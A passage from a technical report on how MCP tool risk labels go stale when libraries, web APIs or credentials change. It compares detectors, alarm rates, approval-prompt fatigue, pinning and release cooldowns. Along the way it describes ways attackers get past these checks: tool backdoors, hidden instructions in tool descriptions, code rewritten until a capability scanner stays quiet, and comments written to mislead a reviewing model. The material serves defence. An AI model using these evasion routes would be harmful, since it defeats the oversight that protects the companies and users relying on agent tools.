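The npm data ended in April 2020. For Java, the review by Chen, Bi and colleagues cites a study in which indirect libraries were the most common single cause of breaks that stopped client programs from compiling, accounting for 20.4% of them. The npm share was much higher, but the npm study counted failed installations and tests rather than compilation errors. npm projects also commonly accept ranges of versions, which let in new releases of indirect libraries automatically.

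The review also reports that maintainers of Java libraries break popular functions about as often as unpopular ones, perhaps because they don't know which functions other people use. A library's delete function could therefore change even if thousands of programs call it.

### Changes in web APIs

In the npm experiment, 8.1% of the tested releases failed because they relied on something outside the package that was no longer available, such as data from a web service or a package removed from npm. No lock file could have prevented these failures.

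For web APIs, researchers usually compare successive versions of a service's machine-readable specification, written in the OpenAPI format. Serbout and Pautasso compared the histories of 3,075 APIs in this way, and the review by Chen, Bi and colleagues reports their most common findings:

| Change in the specification | APIs affected | Share of the 3,075 | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| An address disappears without a deprecation notice | 1,211 | 39% | Not given |
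| A field in a response changes type | 714 | 23% | 23,048 |
| A required field disappears from a response | 409 | 13% | 12,587 |
| A response field loses one of its permitted values | 319 | 10% | 21,210 |

More than three quarters of the APIs had no changes to a response type, while the 714 that did averaged about 32 each. So, as with MCP servers, a company would learn more from the history of the services it uses than from an overall average.

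All four changes make requests stop working or make answers look different. They can make a tool fail or mislead the model, but they don't directly give a working request a larger effect.

Some of these entries may be corrections to mistakes in the specification rather than changes in the service. When Mastouri and colleagues generated MCP servers automatically from real specifications, 76% of the tools they sampled worked. They then used the services' documentation to correct the specifications, for instance by adding missing authentication details or fixing web addresses, and the share rose to 94.2%. A comparison of the old and corrected specifications would have shown differences even though the services hadn't changed.

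Sometimes a service also changes when its specification doesn't. Godefroid and colleagues found that responses from networking APIs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, began to include a new field, ipTags, before the specification mentioned it. Programs that couldn't handle an unknown field failed.

A specification can also match the service exactly and still leave out what a label needs. The entry for archiving a ticket might look like this:

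```yaml
/tickets/{id}/archive:
  post:
    summary: Archive a ticket
    responses:
      "200":
        description: The ticket is archived
```

Every line is still true after the helpdesk company introduces the 30-day erasure rule. The service accepts the same request, returns the same response and archives the ticket, but it now erases the ticket after 30 days. A comparison would not detect this change because the format has no standard field for how long the service keeps data or whether anyone can undo a request.

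The request's HTTP method doesn't help much either. Mastouri and colleagues classified GET operations as read-only, DELETE as destructive, and POST, PUT and PATCH as changes to data. This is reasonable for sorting thousands of operations, but it would label archive_ticket an ordinary change to data both before and after the new rule.

### When an existing credential can do more

A service can also expand what a credential permits. Of the 87 fully REST-backed servers that Mastouri and colleagues studied, 48.3% used an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account. Another 17.2% used a similar token, and only 10.3% used OAuth 2.0, in which a credential normally comes with named permissions. Some services let an administrator restrict an API key, but the string doesn't show what it permits.

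MCP servers generally offer only part of what the underlying service can do. Among 42 servers with an official OpenAPI specification, the median server exposed 19% of the API's operations. GitHub's API had more than 600 operations, while its MCP server had 51 tools. Unless someone has restricted the server's credential, it may permit many operations that no tool offers. When the service adds an operation, the credential may permit that too, even though the tool list hasn't changed.

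DHIS2, a health information system, changed the permission for one operation in version 2.27. According to the review by Chen, Bi and colleagues, an account that sent a request to the predictor/run address had previously needed the right F_PREDICTOR_ADD, and now needed F_PREDICTOR_RUN instead. Accounts with only the old right could no longer run predictors, while any with only the new right now could, even though nobody had reissued their credentials. The review doesn't record whether any account gained access this way, and the change may well have been an improvement, since the new right describes the operation better. But a company that had labelled its tools by the rights in their credentials would have had to check those labels again.

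The postmark-mcp backdoor is a clearer example of a call that stayed the same while its effect grew, but it was a deliberate change to the server, whereas the DHIS2 change was ordinary service maintenance.

### No count by consequence class

These studies record whether a program fails, which kind of code changed, or whether the version number indicated a breaking change. None of them sorts changes by consequence class, so a company can't learn from them how many of its "reversible write" labels will become invalid next year.

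A change in behaviour doesn't always affect a tool's label. The new gamma default produces a different model, the lodash change returns fewer elements, and terser adds brackets to its output, but a read-only tool built on any of these would still be read-only. None of the examples in the review's overview of five software ecosystems turns a reversible write into an irreversible one. This is only weak evidence that such changes are rare, because the examples were chosen to illustrate compatibility and most come from libraries that don't delete data or send it out.

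The closest figure comes from the Java study by Mostafa and colleagues, as reported in the review by Chen, Bi and colleagues. Of 296 behavioural incompatibilities, 162 changed a return value, 105 changed how a method reports errors, and 29 (9.8%) changed a program's internal state or added or removed a side effect. Only the last group resembles a change in consequences, and even those changes may affect only the program itself. In the review's example, a new version of Android required an extra step before an app displayed a date, and apps that skipped the step showed the text cut off.

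The 9.8% isn't an upper limit either, because a changed return value can lead to a different write later. Suppose the helpdesk server gets a list of closed tickets from its library and archives each one. If a new release of the library adds tickets from the privacy queue to that list, and the credential covers that queue, the service will erase them. A study of the library alone would record only the changed return value.

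Kong and colleagues have published their collection of breaking changes, including 203 that altered what happens when a caller leaves a value out. Researchers could check whether each of these lets a call delete, overwrite or disclose more than it did before. This would give a first estimate of how often a changed default changes a label, though only for changes that maintainers noticed and explained. Until then, a company has to use its own re-analyses to estimate λ, the rate of label-changing updates in the earlier formula.

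## Whether software can tell a changed consequence from a harmless change

A company can learn λ from its own re-analyses only if they are correct, which the earlier formula for stale labels assumes. This assumption matters most when a company wants software to update labels unattended. The software would have to detect that release 2.4.2 of the helpdesk library deletes tickets permanently, without flagging every release that only fixes date formatting.

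Researchers have written many programs that compare two versions of a library, mostly to find changes that make other programs fail. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues, describes 43 such approaches. Static methods, which read code without running it, find 95–98% of interface breaks in languages like Java. But changes in behaviour are still largely undetectable unless a project has thorough tests and an explicit statement of what its code should do.

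The reviewers attribute this gap partly to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. Any practical method will therefore miss some changes or raise some false alarms. Software that finds a difference in behaviour also can't determine whether the difference is a fault or an intended improvement, a limitation researchers call the oracle problem.

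The most mature tools analyse Java, while many MCP servers use JavaScript or Python. One tool that compares the types it infers for each version of an npm package found only 14 of 176 breaking changes. The accuracy reported for Java tools may therefore be higher than a company could expect on a typical MCP server.

### Comparing code paths

*Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes Sembid, a static analysis method for finding behavioural breaks in Java libraries. Sembid analyses each function that a library offers to other programs.

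1. It traces the functions that this function calls, directly or indirectly, to a depth of up to 15 calls, and groups neighbouring functions whose code has changed.
2. It works backwards from each group's output to the values, conditions and errors that determine it.
3. It identifies edits that look like typical bug fixes or new features and gives them less weight.
4. It turns the old and new code into graphs and measures how much they differ. A difference above a fixed threshold counts as a possible break.
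5. It checks whether an existing caller could trigger the change and whether the change would reach the function's output.

Zhang and colleagues tested Sembid on 671 functions from 77 pairs of releases. Of these functions, 308 had a behavioural break and 363 had changed code but no break. Sembid found 278 of the breaks (90.3%) and wrongly flagged 64 of the harmless changes (17.6%). The researchers identified the breaks by running old unit tests, which check individual functions, against the new releases. The set therefore excludes breaks that no test exposed, and Sembid may find a smaller share of those.

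In a second trial, the team manually checked 3,846 functions in four minor bug-fix releases and found breaks in 78 of them. Sembid detected 72 of the 78, with 20 false alarms, while the libraries' unit tests detected 16.

These are good results for finding changes that break other programs, but the misses are a problem for consequence labels. Of the 30 breaks that Sembid missed in the first test, 14 affected "secondary output", such as debugging messages and written files. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded this output because client programs mainly use the values that a function returns, but consequence labels describe this kind of effect.

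Suppose the helpdesk library were written in Java and its remove function returned the same confirmation whether it archived a ticket or deleted it. The fifth step would then probably discard the change from archiving to permanent deletion. The fourth step might discard it sooner, because the edit is small. Kong and colleagues criticise Sembid on this point, because many behavioural breaks alter only one condition or a small piece of output and leave the program's structure almost unchanged.

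Uppdatera, another static analysis tool for Java, makes the opposite trade-off. According to Chen and colleagues' review, it compares the two versions of a library statement by statement, maps the calls that lead from the client program into the library, and reports any changed function that the client can reach. It found 74% of the faults that researchers planted in direct dependencies and 64% of those in indirect ones, while the projects' own tests found 47% and 35%.

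Uppdatera should flag the new default in a Java version of remove, because archive_ticket calls that function. It would also flag a harmless rewrite of the function, because it doesn't determine whether a difference matters. Both programs can miss calls constructed only at run time.

### Running both versions

Instead of reading the code, software can run it under both versions and compare the results. CompCheck, which the review also covers, generates tests for this purpose:

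1. It builds a collection of library calls that are known to behave differently after an upgrade, along with the circumstances in which they do.
2. It searches the client program for calls made in similar circumstances.
3. It extracts the code that leads up to each call and reuses existing objects to build a small test.
4. It runs the test with the old and new versions of the library and reports any difference.

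CompCheck found 73.1% of the affected calls that a test could reveal, with no false alarms. That figure excludes calls whose changed behavior no generated test could reveal. The method also works only after someone has recorded the change, so it would be of little use on the day the helpdesk library's new release came out.

Without needing such a collection, SENSOR generates tests using arguments from the client's own code and compares what two versions of the same function do. According to Chen and colleagues, it found 76% of the real problems (recall), and 80% of its reports were correct (precision).

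A generated test would catch a change to permanent deletion only if it checked the ticket afterwards. Comparing return values would miss the change because both versions return the same confirmation. GILESI, a program that records every call into a library during a client's tests, found 96% of planted behavioural breaks, but according to the review it doesn't detect side effects on files or networks.

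A company could adapt the approach by running both versions of archive_ticket against a fake helpdesk service that records every request. The recordings would differ because the old version would send a request to archive the ticket and the new one would send a request to delete it permanently. The accuracy figures above don't apply to this comparison. The comparison would miss the purge option unless a test used it, and a fake service wouldn't reveal the real one's 30-day rule.

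The library's own tests may provide a clue that takes less work to check. According to the review, the Java study by Mostafa and colleagues found that maintainers had also edited the library's tests for 267 of the 296 behavioural incompatibilities (90.2%). If the helpdesk library has a test that restores a removed ticket, its maintainers would have to change or delete that test before making permanent deletion the default. Maintainers edit tests for many other reasons, so a test edit would help an analyst decide what to read first but couldn't establish whether the label is still correct.

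### What language models add

A language model can read a code change with its release notes and explain the difference. This could help with the oracle problem, because maintainers often explain their intent in the notes. But the model first has to find the relevant lines.

In *Who Broke Me?*, Chen and colleagues collected 100 cases in which a library upgrade changed behaviour and broke a Python or JavaScript project. The median difference between the two library versions was 115,866 lines across 168 files. The researchers asked agents to repair each project. Agents given no information about the upgrade could still inspect the installed library, but in most runs they consulted nothing about the new version. Most of their failures happened because they hadn't found the change that broke the project.

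The team's own method, BBCFixer, selects the evidence for the model. It runs a failing test under both versions, records each call into the library, and ranks the calls whose return values differ. It uses the highest-ranked call to pick out the relevant parts of the code difference and gives these to the agent. With two low-priced models, BBCFixer raised the average share of successful repairs by up to 17%.

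The experiment measured repair, where the agent has an easier starting point than in relabelling because it already has evidence that something has broken. When `archive_ticket` starts deleting tickets, there may be no failing test and no difference in return values, so BBCFixer would have nothing to rank. It would fall back on the names of the library functions the server uses, which could still lead the model to `remove`.

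Models more capable than the two in the experiment may search better on their own. A company would have to test this on changes whose consequences it already knows, including small ones like a new default. A malicious publisher could also describe a change as harmless in code comments to mislead the model.

### Comparing capabilities

Capability comparison covers only the sensitive operations a program's code can reach, such as using the network, changing files or starting other programs. When Google (2023) announced Capslock, a program that does this for the Go language, it planned to alert users whenever a package's capabilities changed.

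As Google's *capslock* (2025) explains, the program follows calls through a package and its dependencies to privileged operations in Go's standard library. A comparison takes four steps:

1. Capslock starts from a hand-made list that assigns a capability to each sensitive function in the standard library.
2. For every function in the package, it follows the chain of calls, including calls into other libraries.
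3. If a chain reaches a function on the list, Capslock reports the capability.
4. A companion command, documented in Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025), does this for two revisions of the code and lists the capabilities that the newer one has gained.

The method is easy to automate. git-pkgs' *capcheck* uses Capslock to stop a build when a project gains a capability that isn't in its stored baseline. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that Google also publishes results for Go packages centrally, so analysts don't have to run Capslock themselves.

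Programs that look for sensitive operations can flag only those on their list, and what is on the list depends on who made it. *What's in a Package?* (2024) compares several such programs and builds its own list for Java from documentation, past security fixes and catalogued types of weakness.

Google's documentation page gives no accuracy figure for Capslock. Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) argue in *GoLeash* that static capability analysis both counts operations in imported code that a program never uses and misses operations that the program reaches through plug-ins, code in other languages or calls it constructs as it runs.

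GoLeash monitors a running program and traces each request to the operating system back to the package that made it. It first learns what each package normally does, then reports anything new. Cesarano and colleagues tested it by planting malicious behaviour in the libraries of five large Go projects. GoLeash identified the malicious packages in 98% of cases, compared with 32% for monitoring that treats the whole program as one unit. The planted behaviour included copying files out of the system, which a package for local data processing has no reason to do. GoLeash isn't designed to catch a faulty change that uses only the access a package already has.

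Comparing capabilities can also produce many warnings. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) examined past updates of packages for Node.js, the program that runs most JavaScript servers. New capabilities appeared in 14.7% of updates that raised only the third version number, about 40% of those that raised the second, and 62.5% of those that raised the first. The study counted every new built-in module or global object as a capability, so many of these updates probably didn't change what a tool could do to anyone's data.

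### One changed value in archive_ticket

Suppose the publisher of archive_ticket had written the server in Go, with a helpdesk library in the same language. The library's new release contains this edit, in simplified form:

```diff
  func Remove(ticketID string) error {
-     return send(ticketID, Options{Permanent: false})
+     return send(ticketID, Options{Permanent: true})
  }
```

The send function makes a request to the helpdesk service, so it needs network access both before and after the edit. A capability comparison therefore finds no difference, even though every call now permanently deletes a ticket. The table shows what the comparison would report for all five changes and for one harmless release.

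| Change | Capabilities before | Capabilities after | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge option added | Network | Network | No |
| Email to the customer through a web service | Network | Network | No |
| Email to the customer by starting a mail program | Network | Network, other programs | Yes |
| Library deletes by default | Network | Network | No |
| Erasure after 30 days | Network | Same code | No |
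| Wider credential | Network | Same code | No |
| Date format now read from a settings file | Network | Network, files | Yes, but the label is still right |

The comparison detects at most one of the five changes, and only if the publisher sends the emails by starting another program. It would also miss the hidden blind copy in postmark-mcp, because that change added a recipient to an email the server was already sending.

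It would help to add the helpdesk library's own operations to the list, with "archive a ticket" and "permanently delete a ticket" as separate entries. The software would then have to read the value of Permanent to determine which one a call performs. That is simple here because the value is written in the code. If the value came from a settings file or the model's arguments, the software would have to treat permanent deletion as possible. Somebody would also have to write such a list for every service and keep it up to date.

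### Easier or harder than finding any change

A consequence label should be easier to check than behaviour in general because it has only a few classes. Most behavioural changes, such as a new error message or a different order of search results, can't change a tool's class, so an analyser can concentrate on the code that writes or sends data. The label also provides part of the missing oracle. If staff can no longer restore an archived ticket, the label "reversible write" is wrong, even if the maintainers consider the new behaviour an improvement.

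Overstating a call's risk is also less serious than understating it. An analyser that can't determine whether a call deletes a ticket may assume that it does. The label might then overstate the risk, but no dangerous call would run without approval.

Much of the effect happens outside the code under comparison. A program that reads only the helpdesk server's code can find a request to another company's service, but it can't determine the consequence without information about what that service does with the request. A label also has to cover the worst possible call, so a thousand tests that archive tickets correctly don't rule out an untested option that erases them. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can decide for every server whether some input will make it delete data.

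How well software can detect a changed consequence depends on the kind of tool. If a text formatter starts connecting to the internet, a capability comparison has a good chance of detecting it. But a tool that only sends requests to a web service needs the same network access to archive something as to delete it. Most of the servers that Mastouri and colleagues traced were thin wrappers of this kind. For these tools, a changed consequence is probably harder to detect than most changes in behaviour, unless the software compares the content of the requests.

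### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if few updates change a label. Calculating the share of alarms that are false requires the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of label-changing updates it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless updates it does not flag.

Suppose 2% of updates change a tool's label, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These values are invented. Among 1,000 updates:

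- 20 change the label. The detector flags 18 of them and misses 2.
- 980 are harmless. The detector wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 49.
- The detector raises 18 + 49 = 67 alarms, of which 18, or about 27%, are real.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

where p is the share of updates that change the label, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The next table changes one value at a time.

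| Values | Alarms per 1,000 updates | Real alarms | Share real | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 67 | 18 | 27% | 2 |
| Specificity 82% | 194 | 18 | 9% | 2 |
| Specificity 99% | 28 | 18 | 65% | 2 |
| Sensitivity 50% | 59 | 10 | 17% | 10 |
| 0.5% of updates change the label | 54 | 4.5 | 8% | 0.5 |

The 82% comes from Sembid's first test, where it wrongly flagged 64 of 363 harmless changes. Its precision was still 81%, because 46% of the functions had a break. If only 2% had a break, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct. In Sembid's second trial, specificity was about 96% among functions whose code had changed, so the invented 95% is plausible. But both trials measured behavioural breaks in single functions, and a detector of changed consequences might not do as well on whole updates.

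### Relabelling without review

Because only 27% of the alarms are real, an alarm is poor grounds for announcing that a tool has become dangerous, but it may be good enough for deciding which updates a person should review. With the detector, a careful company reviews 67 updates instead of all 1,000 and finds 18 of the 20 that matter.

Software could also raise a label as soon as the detector flags an update, and leave lowering it to a person. This is safe, but 49 harmless updates in every 1,000 would cause needless approval prompts until somebody reviewed them.

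Automatically lowering a label is riskier. If the software wrongly concludes that a publisher has removed a tool's delete function, the next deletion will run without anyone approving it. A person should confirm the change first, or the company should narrow the credential so that the service refuses deletions anyway.

The company also relies on the detector when it raises no alarm. In the example, it raises no alarm after 933 updates, and the labels for 2 of them, or about 0.2%, are wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for archiving tickets but not for making payments. It also assumes ordinary maintenance. An attacker can run a public program like Capslock before releasing an update and rewrite the code until the program raises no alarm. If a remote operator changes private code, the company can't compare the two versions, so the detector can't catch the change.

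Missed changes also accumulate. In the earlier example of 500 tools with 100 label-changing updates a year, a detector with 90% sensitivity would miss ten of those updates each year. Monthly checks with test tickets could catch some of them, because the checks test the effect directly.

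## What re-approval and old versions cost

A company could avoid a detector's misses by having a person review every changed definition, as people who favour freezing recommend. It could also put off many changes by staying on old code. But reviews take people's attention, and old code keeps its security flaws. People who prefer to recompute labels think these drawbacks outweigh a detector's errors.

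### Alarms from routine rewording

trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a guide for security teams, describes how a routine update sets off false alarms. A developer updates a server from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, the maintainer has reworded three descriptions, and the monitoring program raises three alarms. A rug pull would have produced the same alarms. Servers under development are worse, because their authors edit descriptions all the time. According to the guide, this is the most common reason that teams switch such alarms off in the second month.

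The guide suggests sorting mismatches by version number. A change joins a queue for re-approval if the server's version rose with it, and otherwise somebody investigates at once. This reduces urgent work for the people on call, but the publisher chooses the version number, so a malicious publisher can avoid an immediate investigation by raising it. The postmark-mcp backdoor came in a new version, and a similar attack that also edited a description would have joined the queue as routine maintenance, so the queue helps only if somebody reviews it carefully.

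### How people handle repeated prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so neither figure proves that people are careless. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

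Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

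The study is imperfect evidence about ordinary work. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also published the results to support a product, an automated check that replaces most prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is low enough that a company shouldn't count on approval prompts to catch much.

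The automated check makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

People re-approve tools less often than they approve commands, and they can take their time comparing the old and new versions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people look more closely at larger and rarer requests. They might give changed tools similar attention if their company keeps such reviews rare. None of these figures measures how well people review changed tool definitions.

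### A year of reviews

Suppose a company uses 500 tools, publishers change each definition four times a year, and a review takes three minutes. These values are invented. The yearly total is

500 × 4 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

One specialist could do this in two and a half working weeks. If twenty employees each had to approve the same changes in their own clients, it would take 2,000 hours in total. Someone who stopped reading and spent five seconds on each prompt could clear all 2,000 changes in under three hours, but those reviews would be of very little use.

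If the company's tools changed as those in *SchemaCaps* did, ignoring changes that affect only a title or description would save about 40 hours but let through any instructions hidden in that text.

People who favour recomputing would save more by asking a person only when the new label is more severe than the old one. With a perfect detector and 2% of changes raising a label, that would mean 40 reviews and two hours a year. The imperfect detector from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, gives these results:

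| What reaches a person | Reviews a year | Hours at three minutes each | Label-raising changes that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every changed definition | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Changes that the detector flags | 134 | 6.7 | 4 |

The company could spend 15 minutes on each flagged change and still use only about a third of the original time.

A person who is shown every change may still miss the dangerous ones. If Anthropic's figures for commands applied to tool definitions, which is doubtful, a tired reviewer who saw all 40 label-raising changes would stop 5% of them, or two. A fresher reviewer who saw only the 36 that the detector caught would stop 17%, or about six. The comparison shows that a detector that misses some changes can still be safer than having a person review every change.

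### What the severity rule misses

Suppose the publisher of archive_ticket adds an optional mode parameter, which accepts "standard" or "final". The description doesn't explain that "final" deletes the ticket permanently. If the analyser keeps the label "reversible write", nobody receives a prompt and the agent can delete tickets without approval. If the definition had been frozen, the client would have blocked the changed tool, and a careful reviewer might have asked what "final" meant.

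The rule would also miss changes like the postmark-mcp backdoor, because a tool already in the worst classes can't move to a worse one. It would miss hidden instructions that misuse another tool as well.

Among the changes that the detector didn't flag, the company could review those to tools that can delete or send data, and any new parameter whose meaning isn't clear. This would be more useful than checking a random sample. In the example, a 5% sample would mean about 93 reviews and take under five hours a year, but with only four missed changes among 1,866, it would contain one of them about once every five years.

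### How Chrome asks about extension updates

Chrome has long used a similar rule for extensions, small programs that add features to the browser. An extension has to declare permissions, such as access to particular websites, and the more intrusive ones come with a warning that the user must accept. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission with a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission.

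Google staff have explained on the company's developer forum when Chrome asks users to re-approve an updated extension. According to a reply in *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, this broadly depends on whether the update adds a warning the user hasn't seen before. Adding the permission to set timed alarms, for example, doesn't interrupt anyone because it has no warning. In *Extension new permissions*, Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team told Lobanov (2025) that Chrome doesn't ask again if the user has already agreed to something wider. Idrees (2025) asked in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* whether only new websites count. Dunk answered that Chrome generally disables an extension after any increase in its access, including a new permission to use one of the browser's functions.

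Chrome therefore prompts users only when an update changes what an extension can access. If a user has allowed a shopping extension to read every page, an update could make it copy those pages to an advertiser without triggering a prompt under this rule, as long as it needed no new permission. The same applies to an update that replaces all of the extension's code.

Publishers also lose users under the rule. Maddock, in *losing 50000 chrome extension users*, describes an update that needed permission to allow pop-up windows on a website. The only suitable permission also covered location, microphone and camera, so users saw a much more alarming request than the change warranted. Maddock thinks most of the people he lost had kept the extension installed without using it for some time. Still, such losses give publishers a reason to ask for broad permissions at the start, when users expect a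 prompt, so that later changes need no new consent.

An MCP client that asks for re-approval only when a label becomes more severe would have the same problems and lack one of Chrome's advantages. Chrome enforces its permissions, so an extension without camera access can't turn on the camera. A consequence label doesn't restrict what a tool can do, so a company gets closer to Chrome's rule by asking for re-approval whenever a tool needs a credential with broader access.

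### Pinned code and missed fixes

Keeping old code delays the reviews, but it also keeps known flaws in place until somebody moves the pin.

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured the drawbacks of keeping old versions of npm packages. The study used npm's own software to work out which libraries 10,000 packages and 10,000 GitHub projects would each have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. It then repeated the calculation with every direct dependency pinned to an exact version, assuming that nobody updated the pins during the year.

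| Average per project | As its developers wrote it | All direct dependencies pinned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 | +27% |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 | +47% |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 | −18% |
| Dependency links that accept new releases automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 | −1% |
| Packages installed in several versions at once | 22.38 | 23.51 | +5% |

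Fewer of the links in the fourth row should mean fewer ways for a harmful release to get in. Surprisingly, pinning barely reduced these links, mainly because a project controls only its direct dependencies. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, whose version ranges other people had chosen.

In large projects, pinning can add links. If a project pins one version of a library and another of its dependencies needs a newer version, npm installs both, and each copy may bring in more libraries with their own version ranges. He and colleagues estimate that pinning becomes counterproductive above 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub projects had more than that.

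The median project had no dependency with a known vulnerability, pinned or not, so a minority of projects accounts for the increase in the average. He et al. counted openings for a harmful release rather than actual attacks, and assumed that attackers choose packages at random.

### The reply from supporters of pinning

Supporters of pinning can accept these results and still object to the paper's title, because the experiment pinned only direct dependencies, whereas a lock file also fixes the indirect ones. He et al. recommend lock files for applications, and 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample had one. The study is therefore a good argument against pinning only the server's own version in a launch command, but a weak one against freezing the whole installation.

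Most of the measured downside also came from assuming that nobody would update the pins for a year. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) examined what would happen if Java developers pinned the newest versions each time they released a library. Fresher pins could have fixed vulnerabilities in 10% of the upgrades and would have introduced new ones in 3%. These results support frequent, deliberate updates more than automatic ones.

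Supporters also consider malicious code the greater risk, because it can do damage as soon as it runs, while many vulnerabilities can't be exploited in practice. A survey of 17 experts and 134 developers, cited by He and colleagues, ranked pinning among the three best safeguards against supply-chain attacks relative to cost.

In practice, people are slow to update. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined 978 cases in which a Java project took up a security fix from one of its libraries. In the most common pattern (445 cases), a median of 105 days passed between public disclosure of the flaw and the project's first request for an update. The project then adopted the fix the same day, so the delay came from noticing and starting the update, not from reviewing it. Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing library updates, shortened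 the delay but didn't remove it.

A lock file that nobody maintains would probably be worse than the pins in *Pinning Is Futile*, because it also blocks fixes to indirect dependencies. The security argument for freezing code therefore depends on someone being responsible for updating it.

### Waiting a few days before updating

A waiting period is a compromise between updating immediately and staying on an old version. The software accepts new releases automatically, but only after they have been public for some days, so that people have time to find and remove malicious ones.

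William Woodruff argued for this in November 2025. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. Woodruff called this a very small sample. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of those releases. Both counts include only attacks that somebody found, so they may overstate how well waiting protects against a well-hidden attack.

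Waiting periods spread quickly in 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set one by the end of April, most often seven days, and none had dropped it completely. After malicious releases of two Python packages, PyPI's *incident report litellm telnyx supply chain attack* (2026) recommended waiting periods and gave three days as an example. In July, Dependabot began to wait three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

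Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait to install new releases depend on others to install a bad one first and get hurt. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, says nobody knows how long attacks would go unnoticed if waiting became standard. That is a fair objection to the figures above, because they come from years when few people waited. But victims aren't the only people who discover attacks, and PyPI points out that the delay gives security researchers and the registry's administrators time to respond.

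Waiting also delays fixes. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, but it can recognise one only after somebody has published the vulnerability. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that about 83% of npm vulnerabilities had a fix before they were published, and that maintainers often don't mark such releases as security fixes, so those releases wait like any other. The three-day wait is short compared with a median of 105 days, so it matters little if the update then goes ahead.

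Stricter filters can block more releases that users need, including security fixes. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional rule in pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier one. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

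Waiting has a more basic limitation for consequence labels because it relies on registries removing malware. If the maintainers of the helpdesk library deliberately make permanent deletion the default, nobody will withdraw the release, and it will be just as dangerous after seven days. The wait helps only if another user reports the change or the company uses the time for its own analysis.

### Which cost weighs more for which tools

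With a remote server, the main drawback is the attention that reviews take. The company can't keep the server's old code or delay the new code, so it doesn't miss any fixes by freezing the tool definition. But each mismatch stops the tool until somebody reviews it, which is a lot of disruption when a busy third-party server mostly rewords its descriptions.

Missed fixes matter more for a local server that handles material from strangers, such as web pages, email attachments or support tickets. An attacker who knows of a flaw in an old library may only have to send a file that exploits it. The risk grows with the number of libraries and with how much the server's credential lets it access. For a local text formatter with no network access, an old version is usually harmless, and reviewing every reworded description is mostly wasted effort.

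Tools that make payments or send email justify a review of every change, because a single harmful release can do irreversible damage and the severity rule gives no warning for a tool already in the worst class. A company probably has few such tools. If 20 of the 500 were in this group, spending 15 minutes reviewing each change to them would take 20 hours a year. An old version of one of these tools can also contain an exploitable flaw, so the company has to review security fixes ahead of ordinary releases.
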